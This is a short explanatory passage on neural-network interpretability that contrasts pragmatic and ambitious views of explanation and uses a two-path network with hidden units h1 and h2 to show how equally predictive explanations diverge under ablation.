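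Pragmatists instead judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the network. On this view, two explanations can both be good, and a direction found by alignment search may be valuable because it controls the output, even if the network normally uses a different direction. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as a separate research orientation from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists but warns that a measure of usefulness also needs controls and estimates of uncertainty.

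Rival explanations still matter on the pragmatic view, because an explanation can be useful for one purpose and fail for another. "The output reads h1" and "the output reads h2" predict the two-path network's answers equally well as long as nobody changes it. But if an engineer wants to delete h1 to save computation, the first explanation wrongly predicts that the network will fail, while the second correctly predicts that it will keep working. The reverse is true for deleting h2. If the engineer deletes both, each explanation correctly predicts that the network will fail.
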